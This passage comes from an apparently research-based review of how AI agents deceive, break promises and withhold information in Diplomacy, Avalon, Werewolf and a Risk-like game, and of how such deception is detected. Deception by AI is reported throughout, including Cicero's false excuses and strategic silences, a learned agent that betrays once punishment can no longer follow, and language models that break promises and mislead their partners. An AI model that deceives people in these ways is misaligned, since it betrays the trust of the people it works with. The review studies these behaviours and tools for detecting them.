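
The researchers tested whether talk helped in a separate set of 180 games among copies of Cicero. In each game, three of the seven copies could send messages and the other four were silent. The three used ordinary English in a third of the games; in another third, only messages about moves got through; and in the rest, they sent random messages from old human games. Allowing only messages about moves produced the best results, but the gain over random messages was just 0.2 supply centres, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.5 to 0.9. Playing France instead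 of Russia added 2.8. Cicero's results among its own copies therefore depended far more on its country than on what it said. Its messages could still have helped in games with people, who may respond to them differently.

Li and colleagues labelled eight negotiation tactics in games between people, such as discussing moves, building rapport and apologising. Players who used any of these tactics more in a game year tended to gain more supply centres that year, with correlations from 0.13 to 0.24. Eventual winners also used more of the tactics than losers who held the same number of centres. This does not prove that talking helps players win, since players with better prospects may have more to discuss. The language models they tested used a different mix of tactics from people, and training on human games made the mix more like people's. Li and colleagues compared negotiating style but not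 whether anyone kept a promise, and the models never played against people.

### Agents that punish broken agreements

If people lied to Cicero because they expected no consequences, retaliation should reduce lying. Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022), in *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, tested this in Diplomacy games played only by AI agents. The agents negotiated by agreeing on contracts rather than by writing English. Each contract limited the orders that two players could submit on the next turn. In one version, the only available contract was peace, in which neither side would attack the other's units or supply centres. In the other, a contract specified every move by both players.

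An agent chose a contract by simulating the next turn under different agreements and looking for one that left both sides better off than no deal. When contracts were binding, agents that could negotiate won up to 2.5 times as often as agents that could not. With peace contracts, the advantage was at most 56 per cent.

The researchers then allowed agents to break contracts. A "simple deviator" signs a contract and chooses its moves as if it had not signed. A "conditional deviator" assumes its partner will comply and looks for the best response, which may be an attack on the province the partner has agreed to leave. Against agents that always kept their contracts, deviators won two to three times as often.

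Kramár and colleagues tried two defences. One type of agent refuses all further agreements with a player who has broken one, which reduced the deviators' advantage and sometimes reversed it. The other type, the sanctioning agent, also tries to make the offender lose. For the rest of the game, it chooses moves that maximise

*V*ᵢ − α*V*ⱼ, with α = 1

where *V*ᵢ is its own chance of winning and *V*ⱼ is the offender's. Imagine that one move would give the agent a 20 per cent chance and the offender 25 per cent, while another would give them 18 and 15 per cent. The agent picks the second because 0.18 − 0.15 is greater than 0.20 − 0.25. It gives up two points of its own winning chance to take ten from the offender. When most players were sanctioning agents, conditional deviators won less often than they did.

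Kramár and colleagues next tuned a deviator to play against six sanctioning agents. This "learned deviator" keeps every contract until the immediate gain from breaking one is large enough and the other players are too weak to retaliate effectively. It honoured 99.7 to 99.8 per cent of its contracts. With peace contracts, the games in which it broke a contract lasted 101 turns on average, and the break came at about turn 82. It won 53 per cent of those games. Overall, it won only 1 to 2 per cent more often than the sanctioning agents.

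Sanctions made the agents keep almost all their agreements, but only while the other players could still punish a breach. The learned deviator's record would have given a partner no warning of the breach that mattered most. A percentage of kept promises is misleading in such cases because it counts a minor change of plan the same as a decisive attack. The 24-game study has the same weakness because its detector does not measure how much a broken commitment harmed the other player.

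Punishing also hurts the punisher, especially when many players break agreements. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of sanctioning agents was close to an equilibrium but not in one, so agents that kept learning might stop punishing or start breaking contracts. They suggest that a reputation system or repeated games against the same opponents might make cooperation more stable.

### Promises by language models

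In *Democratizing Diplomacy*, Duffy, Paech and colleagues (2025) had general-purpose language models play without special training, unlike Cicero and the contract agents, which were built for Diplomacy. The models received a written description of the board, then negotiated and submitted orders. All seven players were AI. The researchers tracked promises for four models, each playing France in eight games. One instance of OpenAI's GPT-4o picked out promises in the messages, and another compared them with the next set of orders.

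Gemini 2.5 Flash broke 35 per cent of its promises on average, the lowest rate of the four models, and Kimi-K2 broke 51 per cent, the highest. These rates are not comparable with Cicero's 0.76 per cent, because Duffy and colleagues divide by the number of promises, while the Cicero study divides by the number of messages.

The rates differed sharply by type of promise:

| | Defence | Neutrality | Joint attack | Support |
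|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 19% | 10% | 60% | 66% |
| Qwen3 | 34% | 25% | 62% | 74% |
| Mistral-Small | 29% | 23% | 78% | 76% |
| Kimi-K2 | 49% | 30% | 62% | 72% |

Duffy and colleagues think the models understood the strategic cost of their promises, and broke the ones that would limit them most. But promises to attack or give support are also harder to carry out than promises to stay neutral. Staying neutral only requires leaving a player alone, whereas support requires a correctly written order that matches another player's move. The prompt listed each unit's possible moves but not the ways it could support other countries' units, which the model had to work out. The game software rejected 6 to 14 per cent of the orders in the researchers' benchmark games. Some of the recorded betrayals may therefore have been mistakes.

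The method could also inflate the rates in other ways. The first judge is told to count phrases such as "Let's…" and "We should…" as possible promises, though many people would treat them as suggestions. The second judge counts a failure to act as a breach. The models' standard instructions also told them to expand aggressively, which could discourage them from keeping a peace agreement. When the researchers ran three GPT-4o judges with different randomness settings on 50 messages, the judges agreed 84 per cent of the time. That shows the judge is fairly consistent, but not that a human reader would agree with it.

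Duffy and colleagues could have separated lies from changes of plan, because after each negotiation every model wrote a private summary that included the moves it had agreed to and whether it intended to make them. But the judge of broken promises received only the promises and the later actions, so the published rates combine lies, changes of plan and mistakes.

Keeping agreements may have held OpenAI's o3 back. It clearly outscored Kimi-K2 when neither could send messages, but its lead almost disappeared when they could negotiate. Duffy and colleagues suspect that o3's good relations with its allies made it less likely to take their territory, but did not test this directly.

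### A conquest game with human players

*Cooperate to Compete* (O'Neill, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) studied language models in a simpler game based on Risk. Four players fight over 12 territories, and each has a secret goal of controlling two particular regions. Players see only the territories they hold or border. On their turn, they may send up to two troops to help an opponent and open one private negotiation, but any deals they make are not binding.

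Forty students and faculty members at the researchers' university played 82 games, each with one person against three AI agents. The researchers then replayed the same 82 starting positions with AI models in the person's seat, first a mix of six models and then Gemini 3.1 Pro. People won 41.5 per cent of their games, compared with 22.0 per cent for the mixed models and 44.6 per cent for Gemini.

A language model extracted the agreements from each conversation, and a program checked whether players carried them out. People kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements, the mixed models 70.2 per cent and Gemini 77.7 per cent. People were significantly less reliable than Gemini, but their difference from the mixed models was well within chance (p = 0.43). The paper's abstract nevertheless describes people as significantly less reliable than the AI agents, without limiting the claim to Gemini.

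The AI rates also come entirely from the games without people, so they show how often AI agents kept agreements with other AI agents, while the human rate shows how often people kept agreements with AI agents. The comparison therefore doesn't show how reliably the models kept agreements with people. The agreements also differed in content: people's deals had fewer parts, and about one in 16 included a promise of troops, while the mixed models made 0.38 such promises per deal.

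O'Neill and colleagues also used a language model to check the agents' messages and private reasoning for deception. It detected deception in 20 per cent of the mixed models' negotiations and 31 per cent of Gemini's. Gemini therefore misled its partners more often, even though it kept more of its agreements. A player can do both by making few promises, or by keeping a deal while hiding its purpose. The researchers could not calculate a comparable figure for people because they had no record of people's private reasoning.

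In further games without people, O'Neill and colleagues told one agent to deceive others when necessary. It deceived in 83 per cent of negotiations, up from 21 per cent, but the share of agreements it kept fell only from 71 to 62 per cent. It won 32.7 per cent of its games, up from 22.2 per cent. An agent that could not negotiate won 12.3 per cent, so negotiating helped much more here than in the games among copies of Cicero. Another agent, told to stay with a single partner, kept 77 per cent of its agreements and deceived in 7 per cent of negotiations. It won 16.7 per cent of its games, though the drop from 22.2 per cent could be chance.

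## Lying, changing plans and withholding information

Comparing a player's promises with their final orders doesn't show whether they lied or later changed their plan. Cicero's critics and its makers largely agree about what it wrote and did, but disagree about what it was planning when it wrote its messages and how much that matters.

### Definitions with and without a mind

Most philosophical definitions of lying refer to the speaker's state of mind. On the traditional definition, to lie is to say something you believe is false, intending the listener to believe it. The philosopher Roy Sorensen doesn't require this intention and counts any assertion of something the speaker doesn't believe as a lie. For example, a defendant might deny doing something the courtroom has just watched him do on video. He doesn't expect to fool anyone, so he is lying only on Sorensen's definition.

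Players can deceive without lying, for example by staying silent or faking an attack. *More Victories, Less Cooperation* follows the philosophers Chisholm and Feehan in defining deception as saying something to change another's belief. Taken literally, this definition includes honest arguments and excludes silence. The paper's working measure, broken commitments, is much narrower.

*AI Deception*, a 2024 survey in the journal *Patterns* by Peter Park, Simon Goldstein and colleagues, defines deception by an AI system as systematically causing others to believe false things, as a way of promoting some result other than telling the truth, such as winning a game. Park and colleagues chose this functional definition, which doesn't require the system to have beliefs or desires, because it is controversial whether AI systems have them and false beliefs can harm people either way.

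The definitions give different answers in some ordinary cases:

| | Traditional lie | Lie, for Sorensen | Deception, for Park and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| A promise the speaker never meant to keep, which the listener believes | Yes | Yes | Yes, if part of a pattern |
| The same promise, but the listener sees through it | Yes | Yes | No |
| A falsehood meant to fool nobody | No | Yes | No |
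| A sincere promise, quietly dropped for gain | No | No | Yes, if part of a pattern |
| A true remark that misleads | No | No | Yes, if part of a pattern |

The survey gives an example of remarks that mislead without being false. When language models played a murder game, the killer would say how sad it was that the victim had died, and such remarks made the other players less likely to identify it as the killer.

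The functional definition is so broad that the survey applies it even to language models that repeat popular misconceptions, because they are trained to imitate human text rather than to be accurate. Any agent built to win a game also has a goal other than truth. To prove that such an agent deceives, a critic therefore mainly has to show that it systematically produces false beliefs, which a few striking exchanges cannot establish.

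Park and colleagues also say that the relevant question is whether people would call the same behaviour deceptive in a human. But people usually decide that by asking what the human intended. A friend who promises to help you move house and is then called in to work has let you down without deceiving you. This test brings back the question of intent, which the definition was meant to avoid.

In an appendix, they argue that AI systems may have beliefs and goals. According to functionalism, a popular view in the philosophy of mind, a state counts as a belief or a desire because of the role it plays, whatever the system is made of. Some functionalists are satisfied if beliefs and desires are the best way to explain what the system does. Others also require internal representations that have meaning and cause behaviour. By contrast, Rhiannon Williams (2024) writes in *AI systems are getting better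 at tricking us*, an article for MIT Technology Review, that the models have no intent. If she is right, no AI system can lie in the traditional sense.

Lying is easier to identify in Cicero's case than in most because Cicero stored the orders it was planning and passed them to its language model. A promise that contradicts those orders is the closest thing to a lie that Cicero could produce, whether or not a stored plan is a real intention. Comparing messages with the plan only works for statements about moves, since the plan contained nothing about Cicero's reasons or its private life.

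An agent can also mislead people without words. *AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu et al., 2026), a collection of first-hand accounts of surprising AI behaviour, includes one from Markus Zijlstra, an expert Diplomacy player who helped develop Cicero. He describes a game without messages in which he played Austria and Diplodocus, another Meta agent, played Italy. Diplodocus moved into one of his home centres, which players normally treat as an act of war. It then built fleets and repeatedly supported his units for no tactical purpose, which he read as an offer to cooperate. When he began working with it and left himself a little exposed, it immediately launched a crippling attack. Its moves gave Zijlstra a false belief and it profited, but we cannot tell from one game whether it was already planning the attack while it supported him.

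### Four exchanges from Cicero's games

Park and colleagues describe four cases in which they say Cicero was dishonest. Other people had posted two of them on Twitter. In Park and colleagues' view, an honest commitment must be honest when made, and the speaker must then keep it.

In the first case, Cicero played France. It agreed with Germany to invade the North Sea, then told England that it would defend England if anyone invaded there. Once England was convinced, Cicero told Germany that they were ready to attack and that England thought France was supporting it. Park and colleagues call this premeditated deception. They argue that a change of mind cannot explain it, because Cicero made the promise to England after planning the attack with Germany.

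If a human had done this, the order of events would be close to conclusive evidence of lying. But Cicero recomputed its plan with every message. It could have planned an attack while writing to Germany, support for England while writing to England, and an attack again a few minutes later, so that every message matched its plan at the time. This explanation requires two reversals, both at convenient moments, and people would hardly call a plan that changes so quickly an intention.

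The plan may instead have been hostile throughout, and the language model may have written a message that did not match it. Bakhtin and colleagues acknowledge that hostile plans sometimes gave the model inputs unlike those in its training data, because people rarely tell a victim honestly that they are about to attack. A model trained mostly on friendly messages to trusting neighbours may write one even when the plan is to attack, and the team's filter did not catch every such contradiction. If so, the promise to England contradicted Cicero's stored plan when Cicero sent it, even though the developers had tried to prevent that.

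Cicero's remark to Germany about what England believed could have come from imitating people, although it looks especially incriminating. When it wrote to Germany, the language model had access to all of Cicero's conversations, including the one with England, and a person plotting with Germany might well have mentioned England's belief. Park and colleagues base their argument on the order of the messages, but the plan Cicero had stored when it wrote to England would show whether it was lying then or changed its plan later.

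The second case looks more like a change of plan. Cicero, again as France, agreed with England to create a demilitarised zone, an area that both would keep their units out of. It soon proposed to Germany that the two of them attack England. Nothing in the exchange suggests that Cicero was planning the attack when it made the agreement. But such agreements usually last for several turns, and Cicero's planner chose moves only for the current one, so Cicero was promising to stay out of the zone in turns that its planner had not considered. A person who backs out of an agreement in good faith would also normally tell the other side, and Cicero had no rule that made it do so.

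In an online discussion, *There doesn't need to be a deception module or a deception neuron*, one participant blames such cases on Cicero's weak model of itself, which left it unable to foresee how readily it would change its plans. The commenter expects that a better self-model would replace this unintentional deception with intentional deception, because playing Diplomacy optimally requires some deception. An agent that knew it would probably break a promise could also decline to make it, though it might then find fewer allies.

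In the third case, Cicero played Austria and attacked Russia, a human player with whom it had a non-aggression agreement. When Russia asked why, Cicero replied that it had thought Russia would take the guaranteed gains in Turkey and then betray it. The attack broke a commitment, but the exchange does not show whether Cicero had already planned the attack when it made the agreement.

Cicero's explanation may or may not have been true. The planner predicted other players' moves, so it might have expected Russia to attack. But the language model received no record of why the planner had chosen its orders. Bakhtin and colleagues found that the model had little ability to explain the reasoning behind a complex set of actions, and they trained classifiers to catch its poor justifications. The model most likely imitated what a human player would say after a stab, so if the reason it gave was correct,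 that was probably luck.

In the fourth case, Cicero's servers failed for ten minutes during a game, and a player later asked where it had been. Cicero, playing France, said it was on the phone with its girlfriend. Emily Dinan, one of its developers, posted the exchange on Twitter with a "lol". Park and colleagues call the reply a bald-faced lie that may have increased the player's trust by making Cicero seem human. In their appendix, they attribute the lie to Cicero's goal of winning the game.

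Cicero's explanation for its absence was plainly false, and no change of plan could excuse it. But Cicero had no information about the absence to report or conceal. Its language model had learned from messages between people, who do have girlfriends and phone calls, so imitation explains the answer without any strategy. Under the traditional definition, the answer was a lie only if Cicero believed it was false. If a program can assert things at all, the answer might be a lie under Sorensen's definition, because Cicero asserted something it did not believe. The functional definition requires a pattern, which one excuse does not establish, but the developers' list of blocked phrases suggests that invented remarks of this sort were common.

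### Silence and a useful excuse

In *AI Finds A Way*, Zijlstra says that Cicero more regularly misled people by going silent. It generally did not lie about what it was doing, but it often stopped writing to a player once it had settled on a plan that the player would dislike. Cicero would generate several honest messages about the plan, and the filter that compared messages by their strategic value would reject them all. The filter sometimes also rejected every reply to an ally who had turned down Cicero's proposal and suggested something worse for Cicero, so the ally received no answer.

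Staying silent about a planned attack is not lying, and Diplomacy does not require players to announce attacks. The silence can still deceive another player who takes it to mean that an earlier agreement stands. A player who noticed that Cicero tended to go silent before attacking could have treated its silence as a warning, but the players in the league did not know that they were dealing with an agent or that it filtered its messages.

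In the next round of negotiation, Cicero quite often apologised, writing that it had not seen the player's message in time and would otherwise have changed its orders. Zijlstra presumes that it picked this up from human players, who often say such things after not replying. The excuse worked surprisingly well, as long as Cicero did not use it repeatedly on the same player. People often accepted it as an honest mistake and kept working with Cicero, which was now in a better position than if it had agreed to their request.

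This excuse is stronger evidence for Park and colleagues' conclusion than any of their four cases. It was false whenever Cicero had received the message and taken it into account when planning its orders. According to Zijlstra, Cicero used the excuse often, people believed it, and it helped Cicero. That closely fits the functional definition, even if no part of Cicero represented the excuse as false. A count of broken commitments would miss it because it is a claim about the past and not a promise. However, Zijlstra's account is a recollection, and he does not say how many times Cicero used the excuse.

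### What Park's group and Meta disagree about

Williams reports that Meta neither confirmed nor denied that Cicero had behaved deceitfully, and an Agence France-Presse story in the Taipei Times (2024) says the company did not contest the claim. Instead, a spokesperson told Williams that Cicero was purely a research project, built solely to play Diplomacy, and that Meta had no plans to use the research in its products.

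The developers had given a more substantive defence in their Reddit answers, before the survey appeared. Andrew Goff, writing as MetaAI_Official, defended the claim that Cicero lied only by accident. He said the team had observed that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them and "genuinely" changed its plan later. He had been able to look at the plans behind the messages, but he was giving a general impression and not responding to the North Sea case.

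The dispute is partly about what honesty requires. Park and colleagues require a speaker to keep a promise as well as mean it, while the developers claimed only that Cicero meant its messages when it sent them. Park and colleagues take Mike Lewis's claim that Cicero would "never intentionally backstab" to mean that it would never attack its allies. But their survey's reference list includes more of Lewis's tweet, in which he explained that all of Cicero's messages corresponded to actions it currently planned to take. The demilitarised zone and the attack on Russia are therefore consistent with his claim, though they show how little protection it gave an ally.

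The North Sea case challenges Lewis's statement that all of Cicero's messages corresponded to its current plans. If Cicero's stored plan was to attack when it promised to defend England, at least one message did not match its plan. The developers already knew this could happen, because their filter had missed some contradictions in testing. Lewis's statement was therefore too strong, even if it fairly described what the team was trying to achieve.

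The two sides also disagree about how common the problem was. Park and colleagues say that Cicero "turned out to be an expert liar" and showed a clear pattern of breaking commitments, but they give no rate. In the later 24-game study, Cicero broke commitments less often than people did. Harry Law, an AI researcher at Cambridge who was not involved in the survey, told Williams that it was good evidence that deception is possible, and that the next step was to find out how likely deception was to cause harm.

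Park and colleagues further claim that Cicero learned to deceive, which suggests that training rewarded it for doing so. But the language model learned only by imitating people and was never rewarded for messages that helped Cicero win. It could pick up false excuses and friendly promises from people, and the value filter, which the developers designed, then removed some honest messages that would have hurt Cicero's position. Cicero could therefore mislead players without anything like the trial and error by which an agent learns to bluff at poker. The difference matters to anyone trying to fix the problem, because changing the filter would make Cicero withhold less information but would do little about false excuses, such as an invented girlfriend.

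The survey's harshest accusation is that Meta persuaded the journal *Science* to publish the false claim that it had built an honest AI. Meta's paper called Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to the players it spoke to. Four exchanges out of thousands of messages cannot refute the claim that Cicero was largely honest. But the paper gave readers little reason to believe the claim, because it did not report how often Cicero kept its promises. The later study supports the claim for specific moves in the current turn. Zijlstra's account suggests that the claim was less true of the reasons Cicero gave for what it had done.

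### Flagging offers that are too good to be true

A player who cannot see the other side's plan can still work out who would gain if a promise were false. *Should I Trust You?* (Wongkamjan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces CTRL-D, a lie detector based on this idea. It uses the part of Cicero that estimates how well each player will do after a given set of moves.

The detector looks for messages in which one player asks another to make a particular move, and extracts that move along with any move that the proposer promises in return. It then calculates what would happen if one side or the other did something else. Let *L* be the listener's expected score and *P* the proposer's. In the brackets, the listener's choice comes first and the proposer's second:

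Bait = *L*(follow, keep) − *L*(own plan, keep)

Switch = *L*(follow, keep) − *L*(follow, betray)

Edge = *P*(follow, betray) − *P*(own plan, betray)

The bait is what the listener would gain by accepting the offer if the proposer is sincere. The switch is what the listener would lose if the proposer betrays them. The edge is what a proposer who plans a betrayal would gain because the listener accepts. Suppose Austria asks Italy for support and promises to leave Italy's border alone, and the expected scores are as follows:

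| | Austria keeps its promise | Austria betrays Italy |
|---|---|---|
| **Italy follows the proposal** | Italy 0.22 | Italy 0.10, Austria 0.20 |
| **Italy sticks to its own plan** | Italy 0.17 | Austria 0.13 |

The bait is 0.22 − 0.17 = 0.05, so the offer is attractive to Italy. The switch is 0.22 − 0.10 = 0.12, so Italy would lose if the offer were false. The edge is 0.20 − 0.13 = 0.07, so Austria would gain from betraying Italy. Italy should therefore be careful.

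The edge resembles Farrell and Rabin's test of whether a message is self-signalling. If the edge is positive, Austria would like Italy to believe the promise even when Austria plans to break it. Whether the promise is self-committing depends on whether Austria would do better by keeping it than by breaking it, which none of the three values measures. If keeping it would earn Austria 0.25, Austria would have no reason to betray Italy, but the three values would be the same.

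The researchers did not set a threshold for these values by hand. They trained a small neural network to predict lies from the three values together with a numerical representation of the message's text. The training data came from 12 games between people who had marked their own lies, which made up about 5 per cent of 17,289 messages. The team then tested the detector on 1,000 other messages from the same games, of which 80 were lies, and compared its precision (how many of its flags were right) and recall (how many of the lies it caught) with those of other detectors:

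| Detector | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
| CTRL-D | 0.95 | 0.24 |
| CTRL-D, with moves extracted by people | 0.96 | 0.30 |
| Earlier neural network using the conversation and the players' relative strength | 0.26 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1, asked whether the message is deceptive | 0.10 | 0.55 |
| Llama 3.1, comparing promised moves with the moves Cicero expects | 0.15 | 0.07 |

CTRL-D caught 19 of the 80 lies and raised one false alarm. With only 20 flagged messages, its true precision could plausibly be anywhere from about 75 per cent to almost 100 per cent. Llama, a general-purpose language model, caught more lies when asked directly, but only because it flagged nearly half of all messages. Its precision was barely better than the 8 per cent expected from flagging messages at random, since 8 per cent of the messages were lies. The Llama version used here had 8 billion parameters, which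 was small even for 2025, so the comparison is weak evidence of what the best language models could do.

Wongkamjan and colleagues say they aimed to maximise recall, so that players would pause over suspicious offers, but their detector, CTRL-D, rarely raises a false alarm and misses three quarters of lies. Of the 61 lies it missed, 41 contained no proposed moves that it could extract. Players also lie by feigning loyalty, making false excuses and withholding information, and the three values reveal little about any of these. For the same reason, CTRL-D would be poorly suited to catching Cicero's remark about its girlfriend or its apologies for not seeing a message in time, and it could not flag Cicero's silences at all. The promise to defend England is closer to what CTRL-D was built to detect.

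In a second test, the researchers ran the detectors on a much larger collection of Diplomacy games, which included conversations between people and Cicero. The senders had not marked their lies, so human reviewers compared the flagged proposals with the senders' final orders. CTRL-D flagged 1.4 per cent of messages, and the reviewers judged 73 per cent of those deceptive. The version of Llama that compared moves flagged 6.6 per cent, and the reviewers judged 28 per cent of those deceptive. Comparing proposals with final orders can count an honest change of plan as deception, so this is a weaker test of lie detection. The researchers did not report separate results for Cicero's messages, so the results do not show how often Cicero lied.

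CTRL-D raised one false alarm in the first test. The player controlling Germany had asked Russia to move a unit into Galicia, and promised not to interfere if Russia kept its Baltic fleet focused on defending Sweden. Germany could have made a short-term gain by betraying Russia, but kept its word. The three values measure the opportunity for betrayal, which honest players often have too. Wongkamjan and colleagues hope to try the warnings on people during live games, where a false alarm could lead a player to lose a reliable ally.

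## Deception that the rules require in hidden-role games

A Diplomacy player can win without lying, and Cicero's developers tried to build an agent that would do so. A werewolf in Werewolf has less choice, because the villagers will vote out a player who admits to being one. All the players have accepted rules that require some of them to mislead the rest, so a false claim to be a villager breaks no commitment and is weak evidence of how the player would behave outside the game. More useful questions are how well an agent misleads when its role requires it, how well it notices others doing so, and whether players on its own side have good reason to trust it.

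Players can only accept rules that require deception if they know about the deception. For *Language Agents with Reinforcement Learning for Strategic Play in the Werewolf Game*, Xu, Yu and colleagues (2023) recruited 160 people to play Werewolf with AI agents, and their consent form warned that the agents might make dishonest statements.

A player's role does not reveal which of their statements are lies. Cui, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Tells of a Lying Machine*, point out that a werewolf may state facts and a villager may be mistaken. Language models make many such mistakes. Good agents in Avalon had no reason to lie about past quests, but when Rahimirad and colleagues had a model check these agents' messages against the record of the game, it found false claims in 9 to 33 per cent of the messages, depending on the agent.

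Approving a party in Avalon requires trust, because a single Evil member can sabotage the quest. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (Serrino, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2019) gives rules under which Good players must vote for success. Only Evil players can therefore sabotage a quest, so the difficulty in deciding whom to trust is working out which side each player is on.

### Updating suspicion after a failed quest

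Suppose Eve is a Good player in a five-player game, and two of the other four players (Alice, Bob, Carol and Dave) are Evil. Eve starts by treating the six possible Evil pairs as equally likely, so she gives each of the four a 50 per cent chance of being Evil. To keep the arithmetic short, assume that every party has two members, that the players learn only whether a quest succeeded, and that each Evil member independently sabotages a quest 70 per cent of the time.

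Alice and Bob go on the first quest, and it fails. To apply Bayes' rule, Eve multiplies the prior probability of each pair by the chance that this pair would have produced the failure, then divides by the total. Because the prior probabilities are equal, she can use the chances of failure alone, which add up to 0.91 + 4 × 0.70 = 3.71.

| Evil pair | Chance that the quest fails | Probability after the failure |
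|---|---|---|
| Alice and Bob | 1 − 0.3² = 0.91 | 0.91 / 3.71 = 24.5% |
| Alice and Carol | 0.70 | 18.9% |
| Alice and Dave | 0.70 | 18.9% |
| Bob and Carol | 0.70 | 18.9% |
| Bob and Dave | 0.70 | 18.9% |
| Carol and Dave | 0 | 0% |

Adding the probabilities of the three pairs that include Alice gives her a 62 per cent chance of being Evil. Bob's chance is also 62 per cent, while Carol's and Dave's each fall to 38 per cent.

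Alice and Carol then go on a second quest, which succeeds. By the same calculation, the probability of being Evil is now 81 per cent for Bob, 62.5 for Dave, 37.5 for Alice and 19 for Carol. Dave has not been on any quest, but Eve now suspects him more because two of the four must be Evil, and Alice and Carol have become less likely to be.

These figures depend heavily on how often Evil players sabotage. If they did so only 30 per cent of the time, Alice would still be at 58 per cent after the second quest. An Evil player who expects Eve to assume a 70 per cent sabotage rate can therefore let a quest succeed to look Good. Similarly, Eve learns nothing from the claim "I'm Good" if Good and Evil players are equally likely to make it.

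### An agent that keeps deduction and talk apart

GRAIL, the Avalon agent that Rahimirad and colleagues built, does this kind of calculation outside its language model. It represents the game as a factor graph, a network that links each player's unknown role to the public record of parties, votes and quest results. One part of the graph enforces the rule that exactly two players are Evil. Another part, a small neural network, estimates from these public events how likely a player is to be Evil. It learned this from more than 100,000 online games with the chat removed, so GRAIL does not need to assume a fixed rate of sabotage.

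An algorithm called max-product belief propagation then combines these estimates. Eve added up all the pairs that included Alice, whereas GRAIL's method compares the most likely assignment of roles in which Alice is Evil with the most likely one in which she is Good. In the example after the first quest, it would compare 0.91 with 0.70.

The language model reads the chat and judges only whether suspicion of each player should rise, fall or stay the same. The program turns this answer into a small adjustment, which counts for little early in the game and more later. Rahimirad and colleagues did not ask the model for probabilities, because language models often handle numbers badly. GRAIL then follows a fixed rule, proposing or approving a party only if every member is more likely Good than Evil. Finally, the language model writes messages that reflect these beliefs.

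In games with only AI players, teams of four GRAIL agents won 75 per cent of games on average against four kinds of Evil team. Teams built on the full-size DeepSeek-R1 won 71 per cent, and teams built on OpenAI's o4-mini won 40 per cent. Most of GRAIL's success came from its graph, since it still won about 75 per cent of its games without any input from the chat, even with a language model of only 8 billion parameters. Agents that relied on a language model alone could be too trusting. A large version of Llama did worse than a smaller one because it tended to agree when Evil players asked to join the party.

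In the games with people, each of the 15 sessions had three human participants. Two played Evil, and the third joined three AI agents on the Good side. Each group played one game with GRAIL and one with o4-mini, in random order. One session was a person short, so a fourth AI agent filled in. To disguise the agents, the researchers ran two sessions at once, so that each participant saw six people in the room, and delayed the agents' messages to imitate typing.

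Rahimirad and colleagues describe GRAIL as the first language agent to defeat human players in a controlled study. Its teams won 10 of their 15 games, compared with four for o4-mini's teams, but a team with an even chance in each game would win at least 10 about 15 per cent of the time. The researchers ran no games with all-human teams, so the study doesn't show how often people win as Good against the same opponents. They chose o4-mini for the comparison because DeepSeek-R1 responded too slowly and unreliably, but the AI-only results suggest that R1 would have been much harder to beat. The evidence for GRAIL's judgement is stronger, because its votes on parties separated Good from Evil players significantly better than the human players' votes did.

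After each game, participants rated the Good players from 1 to 5. Human teammates gave GRAIL 3.90 for contributing to the team's success and 3.69 for helpful comments, compared with 3.50 and 3.40 for o4-mini. Only 14 teammates rated each agent, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The Evil players, who had known everyone's side from the start, rated GRAIL's comments 3.88 for helpfulness, the human Good players' 3.57 and o4-mini's 2.95. Across all raters, GRAIL scored significantly higher than o4-mini on both questions, but its advantage in helpfulness came mostly from the Evil players' ratings.

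A teammate's rating after the game is also an indirect measure of trust. A more direct measure would be how often the human Good player approved parties that included GRAIL agents, compared with parties that included Evil players. Rahimirad and colleagues acknowledge that GRAIL often failed to explain its reasoning persuasively, so it could correctly identify who was Evil without convincing the other players.

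### AI agents on the deceiving side

GRAIL always played Good, so its games with people show how well it detects deception but not how well it deceives. *Secret Robot* (2026), a Princeton senior thesis, tested AI agents as deceivers. People played Avalon in three randomly assigned conditions that varied the number of AI agents on the Evil team. Evil teams with AI agents did far worse than all-human ones, and the pairs of one person and one AI did worst.

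The mixed pairs did worse than the pairs of AI agents. Worse lying by AI agents would not by itself explain this, which suggests that the mixed partners also had trouble working together. Evil players have to protect each other without seeming to and avoid contradicting each other, which is hard when they can't easily predict what their partner will do next. The AI may also have stood out more when its partner was human.

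Earlier studies of people playing with AI agents had less consistent results. DeepRole, built by Serrino and colleagues in 2019, learned Avalon entirely through self-play. It then played with people on a popular website, where they knew which players were bots. It neither wrote nor read messages, so it could mislead people only through its proposals and votes. In games with four people, DeepRole won 60 per cent of 80 games, while people in all-human games won 48 per cent. Part of that lead came from luck, because Evil wins more often and DeepRole was Evil in 43 of the 80 games (54 per cent), compared with the 40 per cent expected in this version. With the usual mix of roles, it would have won about 58 per cent, and the remaining lead is small enough to be chance.

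Werewolf has no quests to reveal information, so players depend more on talk. *Playing the Werewolf game with artificial intelligence for language understanding* (2023) tested an agent called Deep Wolf in a small number of games with four people. Xu and colleagues' agent uses a language model to suggest several things to say or do, and a second program, trained by reinforcement learning, chooses among them. They placed it with six people who knew it was an AI. The table gives win rates for each agent and for people in the same role:

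| | Deceiving side: agent | Deceiving side: people | Other side: agent | Other side: people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepRole, Avalon | 67% | 60% | 51% | 40% |
| Deep Wolf, Werewolf | 29% | 52% | 56% | 55% |
| Xu and colleagues, Werewolf | 67% | 66% | 36% | 38% |

Training for the game may explain some of the difference. When Xu and colleagues used a language model without the second program, it won 54 per cent of its games as a werewolf among people. *Enhance Reasoning for Large Language Models in the Game Werewolf* (2024) placed one person in each game with eight AI players. Its AI werewolves could convince other AI players, but people often found them suspicious.

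Teammates win or lose together, so an agent's win rate also depends on how well its partners lie. Whether the agent can pass as an ordinary player is a separate question. In *Time to Talk*, Eckhaus, Berger and Stanovsky (2025) ran 21 games of Mafia, a close relative of Werewolf, with 64 people. They told the players that one of them was an AI, but not which one. The agent, built on a Llama model with 8 billion parameters, decided when to speak as well as what to say. Timing matters because the players who talked most were the most likely to be voted out.

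The agent won about as often as people did, both as mafia and as an innocent bystander. After the games, 59.6 per cent of people identified the AI correctly, whereas random guesses would have been right only about 15 per cent of the time. Most players therefore noticed something, perhaps that its messages were more than twice as long as people's, though Eckhaus and colleagues conclude that people struggled to identify it. Players could not tell whether the AI was mafia just by recognising it.

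### How language models mislead each other

None of the studies in this part put people and AI agents in the same game. Two compare AI games with human ones, and the others involve only AI players.

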